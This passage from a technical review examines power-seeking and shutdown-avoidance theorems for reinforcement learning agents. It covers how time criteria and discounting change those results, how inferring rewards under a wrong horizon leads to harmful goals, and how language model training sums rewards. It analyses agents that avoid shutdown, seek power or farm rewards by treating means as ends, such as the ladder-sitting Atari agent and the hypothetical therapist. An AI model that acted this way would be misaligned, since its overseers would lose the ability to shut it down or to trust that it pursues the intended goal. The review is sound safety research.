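| Choose at random among all endings | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

(The paper reports that two thirds of the assignments strictly favour a fruit under each of the first four rules. For the fourth rule its own figures give one third, with ties in the rest, though this still satisfies the theorem.)

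All the rules except the last are retargetable. Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible tends to avoid the ghost, because swapping the ghost's utility with a fruit's also swaps which ending is worst. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. The tendency arises because there are more ways to survive than to die immediately, and a decision-maker can have it without wanting anything.

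The Pac-Man example involves no discounting because only the ending has utility. But in a longer game, someone has to choose when to count outcomes, and that choice can reverse the result. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. One is to climb down a ladder, and suppose the other four lead to death. If the agent's utility depends only on its first action, it tends not to climb down, by 4 to 1. If utility depends on what happens later, the agent tends to climb down, since this keeps far more outcomes available.

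Turner and Tadepalli next attach the reward to what is on the screen at step 1,000. There are many more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions favour leaving. This is a time criterion that puts all the weight on step 1,000. If the reward depended on step 100 and leaving the room took 200 steps, the agent couldn't reach any outside screen in time. If the agent receives rewards at every step and discounts them, the outcomes are the visit distributions of Turner and colleagues, and copies again have to match step by step.

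Delay can also matter because outcomes many steps away are often harder for an agent to learn to reach. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the game's first room, so no reward placed outside that room could get it to go there, whatever its discount factor. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed to explore widely, solved the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable because they find more of the outcomes that a reward function could favour. As with the two hidden terminal states described earlier, an outcome counts only if the agent can discover how to reach it.

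### Utility only at the end

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models decisions as finite trees. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others, until the agent reaches a final outcome. Only final outcomes have utility, and the agent maximises expected utility. Each plan gives a probability distribution over final outcomes, called a lottery. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries.

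The agent's utility function is random, but Tarsney assumes very little about its distribution. It has to treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function in advance, and give zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. An agent breaks ties at random. A relation such as "gives more power than" can then be instrumentally convergent in three senses. When the agent chooses between two options, and whatever the distribution:

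- under **weak** convergence, it is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked option as the other;
- under **strict** convergence, it is more likely to take it;
- under **absolute** convergence, it takes it with probability 1.

There are several ways to make "a wider range of lotteries" precise, and they give different results:

| Option X gives more power than option Y if… | Convergence |
|---|---|
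| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery in Y lies in the interior of X's set | Absolute |
| After relabelling outcomes, X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Weak |
| After relabelling outcomes, every lottery in Y lies in the interior of X's set | Strict |

If a lottery is in the interior of X's set, an agent with X can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent prefers some outcome to another, so if its best lottery in Y is in that interior, it can do better with X by shifting probability towards the outcome it prefers.

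Relabelling weakens the result because an extra lottery may never affect the choice. In Tarsney's example, Y gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns Y's lottery into one of X's, so X gives more power. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes Y, and one with the opposite preference takes X. These preferences are equally likely, so an agent is as likely to take Y as X.

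Survival usually gives an agent more power in the simplest sense, which is having more lotteries available. If the agent is destroyed, only one lottery is left, and it could probably have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information also never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns.

Most real choices involve trade-offs that none of these relations can rank. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of decision trees is instrumentally convergent, and an example with four outcomes illustrates the proof. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the others with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An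 agent that wants just one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option more agents prefer depends on how common each kind of agent is.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of limited use for predicting behaviour, except when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an expected utility maximiser wants, it can do no better than absolute power, and by continuity near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The theorems predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is risky.

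### What an outcome includes

In Tarsney's trees, whether the timing of power matters depends on how outcomes are described. If an outcome includes only how things end up, power gained after a century is worth as much as power gained today. If it includes the whole history, power gained late isn't absolute, because the agent can no longer choose what happened earlier.

With discounting, we can calculate how much this matters. Suppose an agent receives a fraction a of the maximum reward at every step. It can give this up for k steps to try for absolute power. With probability p it succeeds and receives the maximum from then on, and otherwise it receives nothing. The attempt is worthwhile if

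p × γᵏ > a.

For k = 100 and p = 1/2, an agent with γ = 0.99 should try only if it receives less than about 18% of the maximum. This threshold is 45% at γ = 0.999 and approaches 50% as γ approaches 1. An agent that already receives more than half of the maximum has no reason to try under any of the three criteria. Tarsney makes a similar exception for agents whose prospects are already very good.

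A discounted sum over a finite history is a utility function on outcomes, so discounting agents fit into the framework. But they violate the assumption that no utility function can be ruled out. Suppose an agent will spend two days, each in place A or place B, and receives a reward of a or b per day. One option lets it spend both days in A or both in B. The other also lets it spend the first day in A and the second in B. This extra history is worth a + γb, which lies between (1+γ)a and (1+γ)b, so it is never strictly the best. An agent that adds up rewards is therefore indifferent between the two options. If the utilities of the three histories are instead independent and uniform, the extra history is the best one a third of the time, and the agent takes the larger option with probability 2/3.

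Strict convergence can fail for agents that add up rewards over time, even without discounting. The absolute result still holds, since it applies to every utility function that isn't constant.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Even if power is useful for most goals under every time criterion, most agents might not pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026):

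- **Goal Realization:** certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad has many uses for money but also cares about fairness, other people and the law, so wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it.

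The best reply to the first gap is that in the formal models, a utility function covers everything the agent cares about, including fairness. If robbing the bank still has the highest expected utility, an agent that maximises it will rob the bank, so for such agents a theorem about what is optimal is also a theorem about what they will do. Tarsney adds that some agents may intrinsically dislike seeking power, but that an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

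The step to catastrophe is harder to defend. Thorstad notes that, in the sense used by Turner and colleagues, an agent with more power is better placed to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. The resource theorem for agents that care about a region comes closest to supporting this step, but it applies only if the gain elsewhere exceeds what the region is worth to the agent. Thorstad wants someone to show whether this is true of a real system. Tarsney's result concerns absolute power, but an agent can have absolute power without disempowering anyone. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering a pizza will all defer to any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer, but leaves the proof to future work.

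*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the related point that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. It considers two kinds of account, one based on probability and one on fit, and argues that neither supports dangerous instrumental convergence. The formal models don't need such an account because they use expected utility, but they therefore cover only agents that expected utility describes well.

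### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are randomly drawn, and asks what a rational agent would then tend to do. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but none towards power as such.

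Two of these biases conflict for plans that seek power. One favors such plans because gaining power gives the agent more choices later, so more of its possible plans begin by gaining power. The other counts against them because they are often less predictable. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, has "no idea" which bias will be stronger in a particular case.

Two small examples show why there is no general answer. Suppose the utilities of all outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A quiet life leads to one certain outcome, while seeking power lets the agent choose between two gambles. Each gamble gives an even chance of two other outcomes, and the gambles share no outcomes. Seeking power is then optimal with probability 37/60, or about 62%. If the agent could choose between two certain outcomes instead of two gambles, the probability would be 2/3, so chance slightly reduces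 the tendency to seek power.

Now suppose the quiet life offers a choice of two certain outcomes, and power offers three gambles, each spread evenly over a huge number of outcomes. Each gamble's good and bad outcomes average out to about 1/2. There is a 3/4 probability that at least one of the two certain outcomes is better than that, so most agents choose the quiet life even though it has fewer options.

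Even if near-absolute power removes the uncertainty, so that both biases favour having it, they may still conflict over whether to try for it. Long plans usually leave more to chance than short ones, so an agent that doesn't discount can still have a reason to avoid a slow route to power. If the plan has the same chance of failing at every step, the effect is the same as discounting what comes after the plan.

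The bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. A defender can reply that an agent choosing now judges the future by its present utility function, and expects to do worse by that standard if its later self wants something else. This reply assumes that rationality requires the agent to plan for its present goal even for times when it will no longer have that goal. Tarsney's theorems avoid the issue by assuming that agents are certain their utilities won't change.

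### Are permuted goals equally likely?

The counting arguments show that most permutations of a goal favour keeping options open. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its actual goal, not on permutations of it. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could have had these values swapped, but that doesn't mean the swap could easily have happened. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, without making the person much more likely to commit one.

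A defender can treat the count as a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the agent, and adjust it as evidence comes in. Suppose 1,000 goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours accepting it. If the designers' methods make each goal that favours accepting shutdown 10,000 times as likely as each goal that favours avoiding it, the odds are 10 to 1 that the agent accepts shutdown. The count still matters because it determines how selective the methods have to be. But this approach treats all goals of the same kind as equally likely, and Thorstad's example suggests that this is wrong too, because blackmail and murder don't each add an independent chance that someone becomes a criminal.

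Thorstad also argues that one could defeat the theorem by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same counting argument, going there is best under most goals. Either this solves the problem of shutdown, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents want.

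The trick works at every discount factor, since Dreamland can copy the other paths step by step. The ordinary comparison with shutdown does not hold at every discount factor, though Thorstad mistakenly says it does. The eight-state environment described earlier provides a counterexample when one state has a reward of 0 and the rest have a reward of 1. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, going left is optimal and going to Off isn't when the 0 is in Off, and the reverse is true when the 0 is in L0 or L1. Two placements of the 0 therefore favor shutdown, and only one favors going left. Under average reward, a 0 in L0 makes no difference, so one placement favors each. The claim about shutdown depends on the average-reward corollary, which Thorstad left out to keep the mathematics simple.

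The best answer to Dreamland is to count only differences that the agent's goals could be about. Turner and Tadepalli do this in one of their examples from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward depends on the items the player carries and not on the exact screen. If an agent stays in the first room because it values a key more than a sword, swapping those two values makes it leave to get the sword. Adding a thousand screens that differ only in wall colour wouldn't affect this argument. But with a single swap, the theorem guarantees only that at least as many goals favour leaving as staying, which is much weaker than the result from counting screens.

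## What happens when a goal inferred under one criterion is pursued under another?

An observer who infers a goal from an agent's behaviour assumes a time criterion to explain that behaviour. A new agent built to pursue the goal also applies a time criterion when choosing its actions. These two criteria can differ from each other and from the one the original agent used. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved that assuming the wrong discount factor γ during inference can give the inferred reward the wrong optimal policies. How much harm this causes also depends on the criterion the new agent applies.

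### An agent that never spends its coin

Suppose an agent either has a coin or doesn't. Without a coin, it can collect one or wait. With a coin, it can spend it or hold it. Spending gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, so at any γ between 0 and 1 the agent alternates between collecting and spending, with a gain of 1/2.

An observer who assumes γ = 0 thinks that the agent cares only about its immediate reward. The behaviour then implies that collecting pays at least as much as waiting, and that spending pays at least as much as holding. It implies nothing else, so both of the inferred rewards in this table fit:

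| Action | True reward | One inferred reward | Another inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spend | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose a new agent maximises the long-run average of the first inferred reward. Alternating between collecting and spending gives (1 + 5)/2 = 3 per step, while holding gives 4, so the new agent collects one coin and holds it forever. Its true gain is 0, the same as if it had never collected anything.

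A discounting agent can make the same mistake. Once it has a coin, holding it forever is worth 4/(1−γ), and alternating between spending and collecting is worth (5 + γ)/(1−γ²). Holding is better when 4(1 + γ) > 5 + γ, which simplifies to γ > 1/3.

The earlier identity for shaping at one γ and optimising at another explains the reversal. The first inferred reward includes a bonus of 4 for any action taken with a coin in hand. At γ = 0 this is potential shaping that doesn't change the best action, because it raises the rewards of spending and holding equally. But an agent that cares about later steps has a reason to keep the coin to keep getting the bonus.

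With the second inferred reward, holding gives no reward, so the new agent collects and spends at every γ. If the four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and only the draws that fit the behaviour at γ = 0 are kept, a new agent with discount factor γ stops collecting and spending in a share γ/(3(1+γ)) of them. That share is 11% at γ = 0.5, 16% at γ = 0.9, and 1/6 under average reward. In half of these cases the agent holds a coin forever, and in the other half it waits forever. Most of the rewards that fit are therefore harmless in this environment, but the observer can't tell from the behaviour which ones they are.

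Even the first inferred reward does no harm if the new agent also uses γ = 0. Xu and colleagues found that a γ below the expert's often improves imitation when data are scarce, but they used the same low γ to infer the reward and to plan with it. Their experiments therefore don't show that it is safe to infer a reward with a short horizon and then give it to a more patient agent.

### When the assumed horizon is too short or too long

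An observer who assumes too short a horizon has to explain actions with delayed benefits by some immediate reward, so useful means look like ends. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere could bring it below 99%. An observer who picks the model with the best predictions may therefore pick the wrong one.

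An observer who assumes a low γ is more likely to mistake work done for a distant goal for work the person enjoys. Suppose a person works for 99 days, with a reward of −1 each day, and reaches the goal on day 100. Without discounting, the goal must be worth at least 99 to justify the work. At γ = 0.99 it must be worth about 170, and at γ = 0.9 about 339,000. At γ = 0 no goal is large enough. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and finds a reward of 339,000 implausible will conclude that the person likes the work, and an assistant that relies on this conclusion might try to find the person more of it.

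Assuming too long a horizon has the opposite effect, because the observer mistakes impatience for indifference or aversion to later rewards. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 takes a prize of 5 instead of a reward of 1 at every later step, a stream worth only 1 to it. An observer who knows the size of the prize and assumes γ = 0.99 infers that the later rewards are worth at most about 0.05 per step, and one who assumes average reward infers that they are worth zero or less. If the second observer settles on a negative number, the new agent will turn down the later rewards even when it could take them without giving anything up.

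Steinhardt and Evans also give an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do some tedious work, such as writing a paper, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A consistent agent would do the work on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last possible day. They compared two models of her behaviour, with the cost of the work fixed at 1:

- The first assumes that Alice acts optimally apart from random errors. After six days of waiting, it implies with high confidence that finishing is worth less to her than the work costs. When she does the work on the last day, the estimate only returns to roughly where it began, because the model attributes the whole sequence to random errors.
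- The second allows for hyperbolic discounting. It never implies with confidence that she doesn't care.

An assistant that used the first model on day six might help Alice to drop the paper.

These examples describe tendencies, and the coin example shows why there is no general rule. If an observer assumes the wrong horizon, different rewards fit the behavior, but the observer may still choose a harmless one.

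More evidence about the agent can sometimes expose a wrong assumption about discounting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies several experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For experts who choose partly at random, it shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward function that explains all the experts, which would expose the error, or there may be one that isn't the true reward function.

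They tested this in a small environment where experts trade the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two experts, every pair of discount factors tried was consistent with exactly one reward, up to a constant, and about 40% of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors were consistent with any reward, and the same was true in two other environments. Each extra expert adds more equations than unknowns, so a wrong assumption is more likely to produce a contradiction. However, this test requires exact knowledge of the experts' choice probabilities. Yao and colleagues note that their algorithm has to accept approximate matches, which lets in some wrong combinations.

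### How a slight confusion of means and ends can do great harm

In the coin example, the observer had to be unlucky to infer a harmful reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a kind of error that people are more likely to make. A state can have a high value because it leads to good things, even if being there is unpleasant. An observer who confuses the two gives the agent a mixture of reward and value:

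inferred reward = (1−β) × true reward + β × value.

Here β is the degree of confusion, between 0 and 1. Marklund and colleagues rank policies by average reward, so the value of a state is its bias under the best policy. They also allow the observer to rescale the mixture or add a constant, since neither changes the ranking of policies.

Their main example has three states, here called Common, Means and End, with rewards of 0, −1 and M. In each of the first two, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave Common succeeds with a small probability ε and leads to Means. From Means the agent can go straight to End, and from End it always returns to Common. The best policy is to keep moving, provided M is above 1. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the numbers are as follows, with the value of Common set to 0:

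| State | True reward | Value | Inferred reward at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| End | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The inferred reward is still far higher in End than in Means, which looks reasonable. But an agent that goes to End then spends about 15 steps in Common, so its inferred reward averages only 1.3 per step. Staying in Means gives 2.6 per step, so an agent that maximises the inferred average stays there. Its true gain is −1, the lowest possible, while the best policy's is 1.1.

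In this case, the agent stays in Means for any β above about 0.13. By Theorem 1 of the paper, the same happens for any β above 0, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. When M is very large, the threshold for β is close to ε, so less confusion is needed to keep the agent in Means when visits to End are rarer.

The new agent's choice also depends on how patient it is. With β = 0.2, a discounting agent stays in Means only if γ is above about 0.925. At γ = 0.9 it goes on to End, because an immediate reward of 19.8 outweighs the long wait that follows. If β is 1, meaning the observer has entirely mistaken value for reward, the agent stays in Means at any γ above about 0.11.

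A common way of learning rewards from people can produce this extreme case. People compare two short fragments of behaviour, and the learning method assumes that they prefer the one with the higher total reward, as if their horizon ended with the fragment. But people may also consider where the fragment leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, provided that each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state example, this learned reward makes the agent stay in Means whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), or about 1.08 at ε = 1/15. Longer fragments produce a mixture of reward and value. The earlier result that comparisons of fragments reveal every reward doesn't apply, because it requires people to judge each fragment only by the rewards within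 it.

The coin example has the same structure. Having a coin is worth 1/2 more than not having one, because the agent is one step closer to spending it. If a new agent receives the value of each state as its reward, it keeps the coin forever.

Some uses of value are harmless. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on rewarding each action by its advantage, which is the value of the action minus the value of the best action in that state. The best actions then all get a reward of 0 and the rest get less, so the optimal policies stay the same. But agents that maximised Knox and colleagues' learned approximations of these advantages did badly in a set of tasks that end.

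### Where the confusion matters

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this error. Some states give a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have a high value and are easy to revisit but give rewards well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general result to future work.

They find the same pattern in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key and finish the level, after which there is nothing more to earn. The trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to make the arrest.

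A hypothetical AI therapist treats patients with compulsive behaviour, such as constant handwashing. It first asks a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then works up to harder exercises. If the therapist gets some reward for each short success, it may repeat the first exercise forever, because a cured patient provides no further reward.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to use keys to open chests. In environments with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make this mistake, since they can explain why collecting keys for their own sake would be wrong. This is a fair reply to the example, but an agent that can explain the difference between a means and an end may still have been rewarded for the wrong one in training.

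For example, suppose people want an agent to shut down, and the agent receives some reward for each step that helps it do so. It may then keep preparing to shut down and never do it. This requires a shutdown reward that the agent can collect only once. If shutting down gives a one-time reward of D and each preparatory step gives p, the agent never shuts down when p/(1−γ) > D. If p is 5% of D, this means any γ above 0.95. But if the agent receives D at every step while it is off, shutting down is better at every γ, because D is greater than p.

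### Goals that fit an agent's training

The same ambiguity arises for developers, because they see an agent's behaviour in training but not the goal it has learned. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in every state visited during training.

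One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the training was compatible with both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar ask what happens when an agent finds itself in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that:

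- the agent has learned a goal, drawn at random from the compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training;
- γ is high enough that the agent can make more than one discounted visit to at least one state it can keep returning to.

(A random draw also needs an upper limit on the rewards, but adding one doesn't affect the argument.)

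The proof swaps rewards, as in the theorems of Turner and Tadepalli. The agent receives the shutdown reward once, so if shutting down is optimal, that reward must be larger than the reward of any state to which the agent can make more than one discounted visit. Swapping the two rewards gives that state the larger one, and continuing becomes better than shutting down. By the same counting as before, if there are n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals.

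The condition on γ is mild. If the agent needs d steps to reach a state and can then stay there, its discounted visit count for that state is γ^(d−1)/(1−γ). This count is above 1 for every positive γ when d = 1, for γ above about 0.82 when d = 10, and for γ above about 0.97 when d = 100. More states therefore count towards n when the agent is more patient.

The condition is much weaker than in the average-reward theorems because shutdown gives a reward only once here, while a terminal state in the models of Turner and colleagues gives one at every step. Suppose ten rooms are one step away, the agent can stay in any of them forever, and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If shutdown is rewarded at every step, it is optimal with probability 1/11. If it is rewarded only once, the probability at γ = 0.9 is less than one in 100 billion. The swap argument therefore greatly understates the tendency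 to avoid shutdown.

Allowing negative rewards again weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown. If rewards are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a Blackwell-optimal agent shuts down when every room has a negative reward. The probability of this is 1/2 with one room and 1/1,024 with ten.

The random draw is the hardest assumption to accept. In CoinRun, most compatible goals attach arbitrary rewards to levels where the coin is not at the end, so a random draw would rarely produce an agent that reliably runs there anyway. Training evidently favours some compatible goals over others, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the favoured goals lead to shutdown.

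### How the compatible goals change with the criterion

The definition of the compatible set doesn't include a discount factor, but the action with the highest expected reward usually depends on one. No published work seems to examine how the set changes with the time criterion, so what follows is inferred from the definitions.

Suppose an agent's training consisted of collecting and spending coins. If we draw the four rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, as before, 6/24 of the resulting goals are compatible with this behaviour at γ = 0 and 7/24 under average reward, but only 5/24 under both. The goals that fit only at γ = 0 include the one that makes a patient agent hoard its coin. Those that fit only under average reward include goals that reward collecting less than waiting, but make collecting worthwhile because it lets the agent spend. Changing the criterion therefore removes some compatible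 goals and adds others.

Using average reward can also leave the inferred goal completely unconstrained. When every training episode ends in a zero-reward terminal state, all policies have the same gain, so any rewards on the other states are compatible with whatever the agent did. Under discounting or Blackwell optimality, the same training still rules out many goals.

These changes don't affect Krakovna and Kramar's result if the agent couldn't reach the swapped states during training, because the rewards in those states then had no influence on which training actions were best under any criterion. However, their listed assumptions don't guarantee that the swapped states were out of reach. The assumptions rule out a way back from the new state to the training states, but the agent may still have been able to visit a swapped state during training and chosen not to.

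Suppose an agent in training always stayed at Desk, though it could have gone to Room and stayed there forever. Someone then puts it in a new state, where it can go to Room or shut down. A goal is compatible with the training if Desk pays at least as much as Room, whichever criterion we use. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 20 and 400 to Desk, Room and shutdown, and three of them are compatible:

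| Desk | Room | Shutdown (paid once) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 or Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 400 | Shuts down | Shuts down | Goes to Room |
| 400 | 1 | 20 | Shuts down | Goes to Room | Goes to Room |
| 400 | 20 | 1 | Goes to Room | Goes to Room | Goes to Room |

By the theorem, at least half of these goals should lead the agent to avoid shutdown at γ = 0.9, since it can make ten discounted visits to Room. But two of the three lead it to shut down. The proof fails at the first row, where swapping the rewards of Room and shutdown would give Room a reward of 400. An agent with that goal would have left Desk for Room during training, so the swapped goal isn't compatible. The proof works if we assume that the agent couldn't have reached the swapped states from any training state.

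## Which criterion fits AI systems as they are trained?

Which goals fit a system's training behaviour depends on the time criterion we assume, so it would help to know which criterion describes real systems. Three quantities are easy to confuse: the discount factor γ in the training algorithm, the system's patience (the weight it gives to later outcomes when it acts), and the length of the tasks it can complete. Developers choose the discount factor, but they have to test the system to find out the other two.

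### Why training algorithms discount

Developers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to what they want the system to achieve. A learning algorithm estimates an action's value from the rewards that follow it, but distant rewards also depend on many later actions and chance events, which add noise to the estimate. A lower γ reduces this noise but biases the algorithm towards short-term results. Dewanto and Gallagher found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned more slowly with a high γ but settled on policies with a lower long-run average reward when γ was low.

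A high γ also makes actions harder to tell apart. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever, and one of its actions wastes a step. That action reduces the total value of 1/(1−γ) by 1, which is a 10% loss at γ = 0.9 but only a 0.1% loss at γ = 0.999. A neural network's value estimates, if accurate to within 1%, would show the loss in the first case but not in the second. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* lists these shrinking gaps among the difficulties of learning over long horizons.

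A developer who wants good long-run performance may therefore train with γ = 0.99 and judge the result by its average reward. In that case γ is a setting of the algorithm, like the size of its learning steps, rather than part of the goal.

### When γ has no effect on the ranking of policies

There is one way of scoring policies for which γ provably makes no difference. Take a policy with recurrent state distribution d, and let r(s) be its expected reward in state s. Its discounted values satisfy

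V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(next state)].

Now average both sides over d. The average of r(s) is the gain. If we draw the present state from d, the next state also has distribution d, because the long-run shares don't change from one step to the next. The average of V(next state) is therefore the same as the average of V(s). Calling this average A, we get

A = gain + γA, so A = gain/(1−γ).

For any given γ, the factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so A and gain rank policies the same way. Sutton and Barto prove this in their reinforcement learning textbook. Naik and colleagues note that it also holds for other ways of discounting, as long as the weights depend only on the delay and have a finite sum, which excludes hyperbolic discounting.

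The proof averages each policy's values over that policy's own long-run states. Most learning algorithms instead compare actions from the agent's current state, so γ matters again. One example is a version of the fork that Naik and colleagues describe in which both branches return to the fork after five steps. The left branch gives a reward of 1 at the first step, and the right branch gives a reward of 2 at the fifth.

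| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the fork, γ = 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Average value over the loop, γ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Value at the fork, γ = 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |
| Average value over the loop, γ = 0.9 | 2 | 4 |

At γ = 0.5, an agent at the fork goes left, even though going right has twice the average value. The average includes the states just before the reward of 2, but the agent at the fork has to wait for that reward.

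The result also fails if we weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. This weighting is the relevant one for training language models, because they always start from a prompt and stop after an answer. If we model the end of an answer as a terminal state with a reward of 0, every policy ends up there permanently, and the formula reduces to 0 = 0.

### How training adds up a language model's rewards

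*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual setup for problems with checkable answers. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the state is the text so far. The language model receives a single reward at the end, 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total reward is the probability of a correct answer. Training also limits the length of the text, so the total is finite even when γ is 1.

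This standard objective is neither discounted nor an average over time. It ranks policies only by their bias, which here is the probability of success. Blackwell optimality would break ties between equally accurate policies in favor of the shorter one.

One could instead treat the next prompt as a continuation of the same process. The gain would then be the number of correct answers per token. Suppose one policy answers 90% of problems correctly using 300 tokens each, and another answers 60% correctly using 100 tokens each. The second policy's gain is 0.006 correct answers per token, twice that of the first. But the first scores higher under the standard objective, because that objective counts every prompt equally however long the answer is.

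In tasks with several turns, a model may receive a reward after each one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the sum of the current and later rewards, sometimes discounted. The effect of a given γ depends on what counts as a step. If a turn has 500 tokens, discounting by 0.999 per token amounts to discounting by about 0.61 per turn.

Whatever γ is, the sum stops at the end of the episode. The objective gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

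### Discounting the length of reasoning

Long reasoning is expensive to run, and the standard objective does nothing to discourage it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently* adds a discount for this purpose. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful answers have an average length of L, its discounted value is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)],

with an error that shrinks like (1−γ)² as γ approaches 1. When γ is close enough to 1, length only breaks ties, which is why the paper aims at Blackwell optimality.

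Even when γ is very close to 1, discounting can favor a less accurate policy that uses fewer tokens. Suppose one policy solves 90% of problems using 300 tokens each, and another solves 88% using 200. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.99978.

The paper also proves that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists within any finite set of policies, even if the set leaves out the best policies overall. This matters for language models, which can't represent every possible policy. Averaging over the prompts gives each policy a single score, so the objection that discounting fails to identify a best policy in such cases doesn't apply here.

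In the experiments, the reward for a correct answer was multiplied by γ^K, where K was the number of reasoning tokens. The reward for correct formatting was not discounted, and tokens in the final answer did not count towards K. Discounting the whole response had lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. The training also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, since a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

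The table compares models trained with and without discounting on six sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, and length is the average number of tokens per response.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Length, undiscounted | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
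| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
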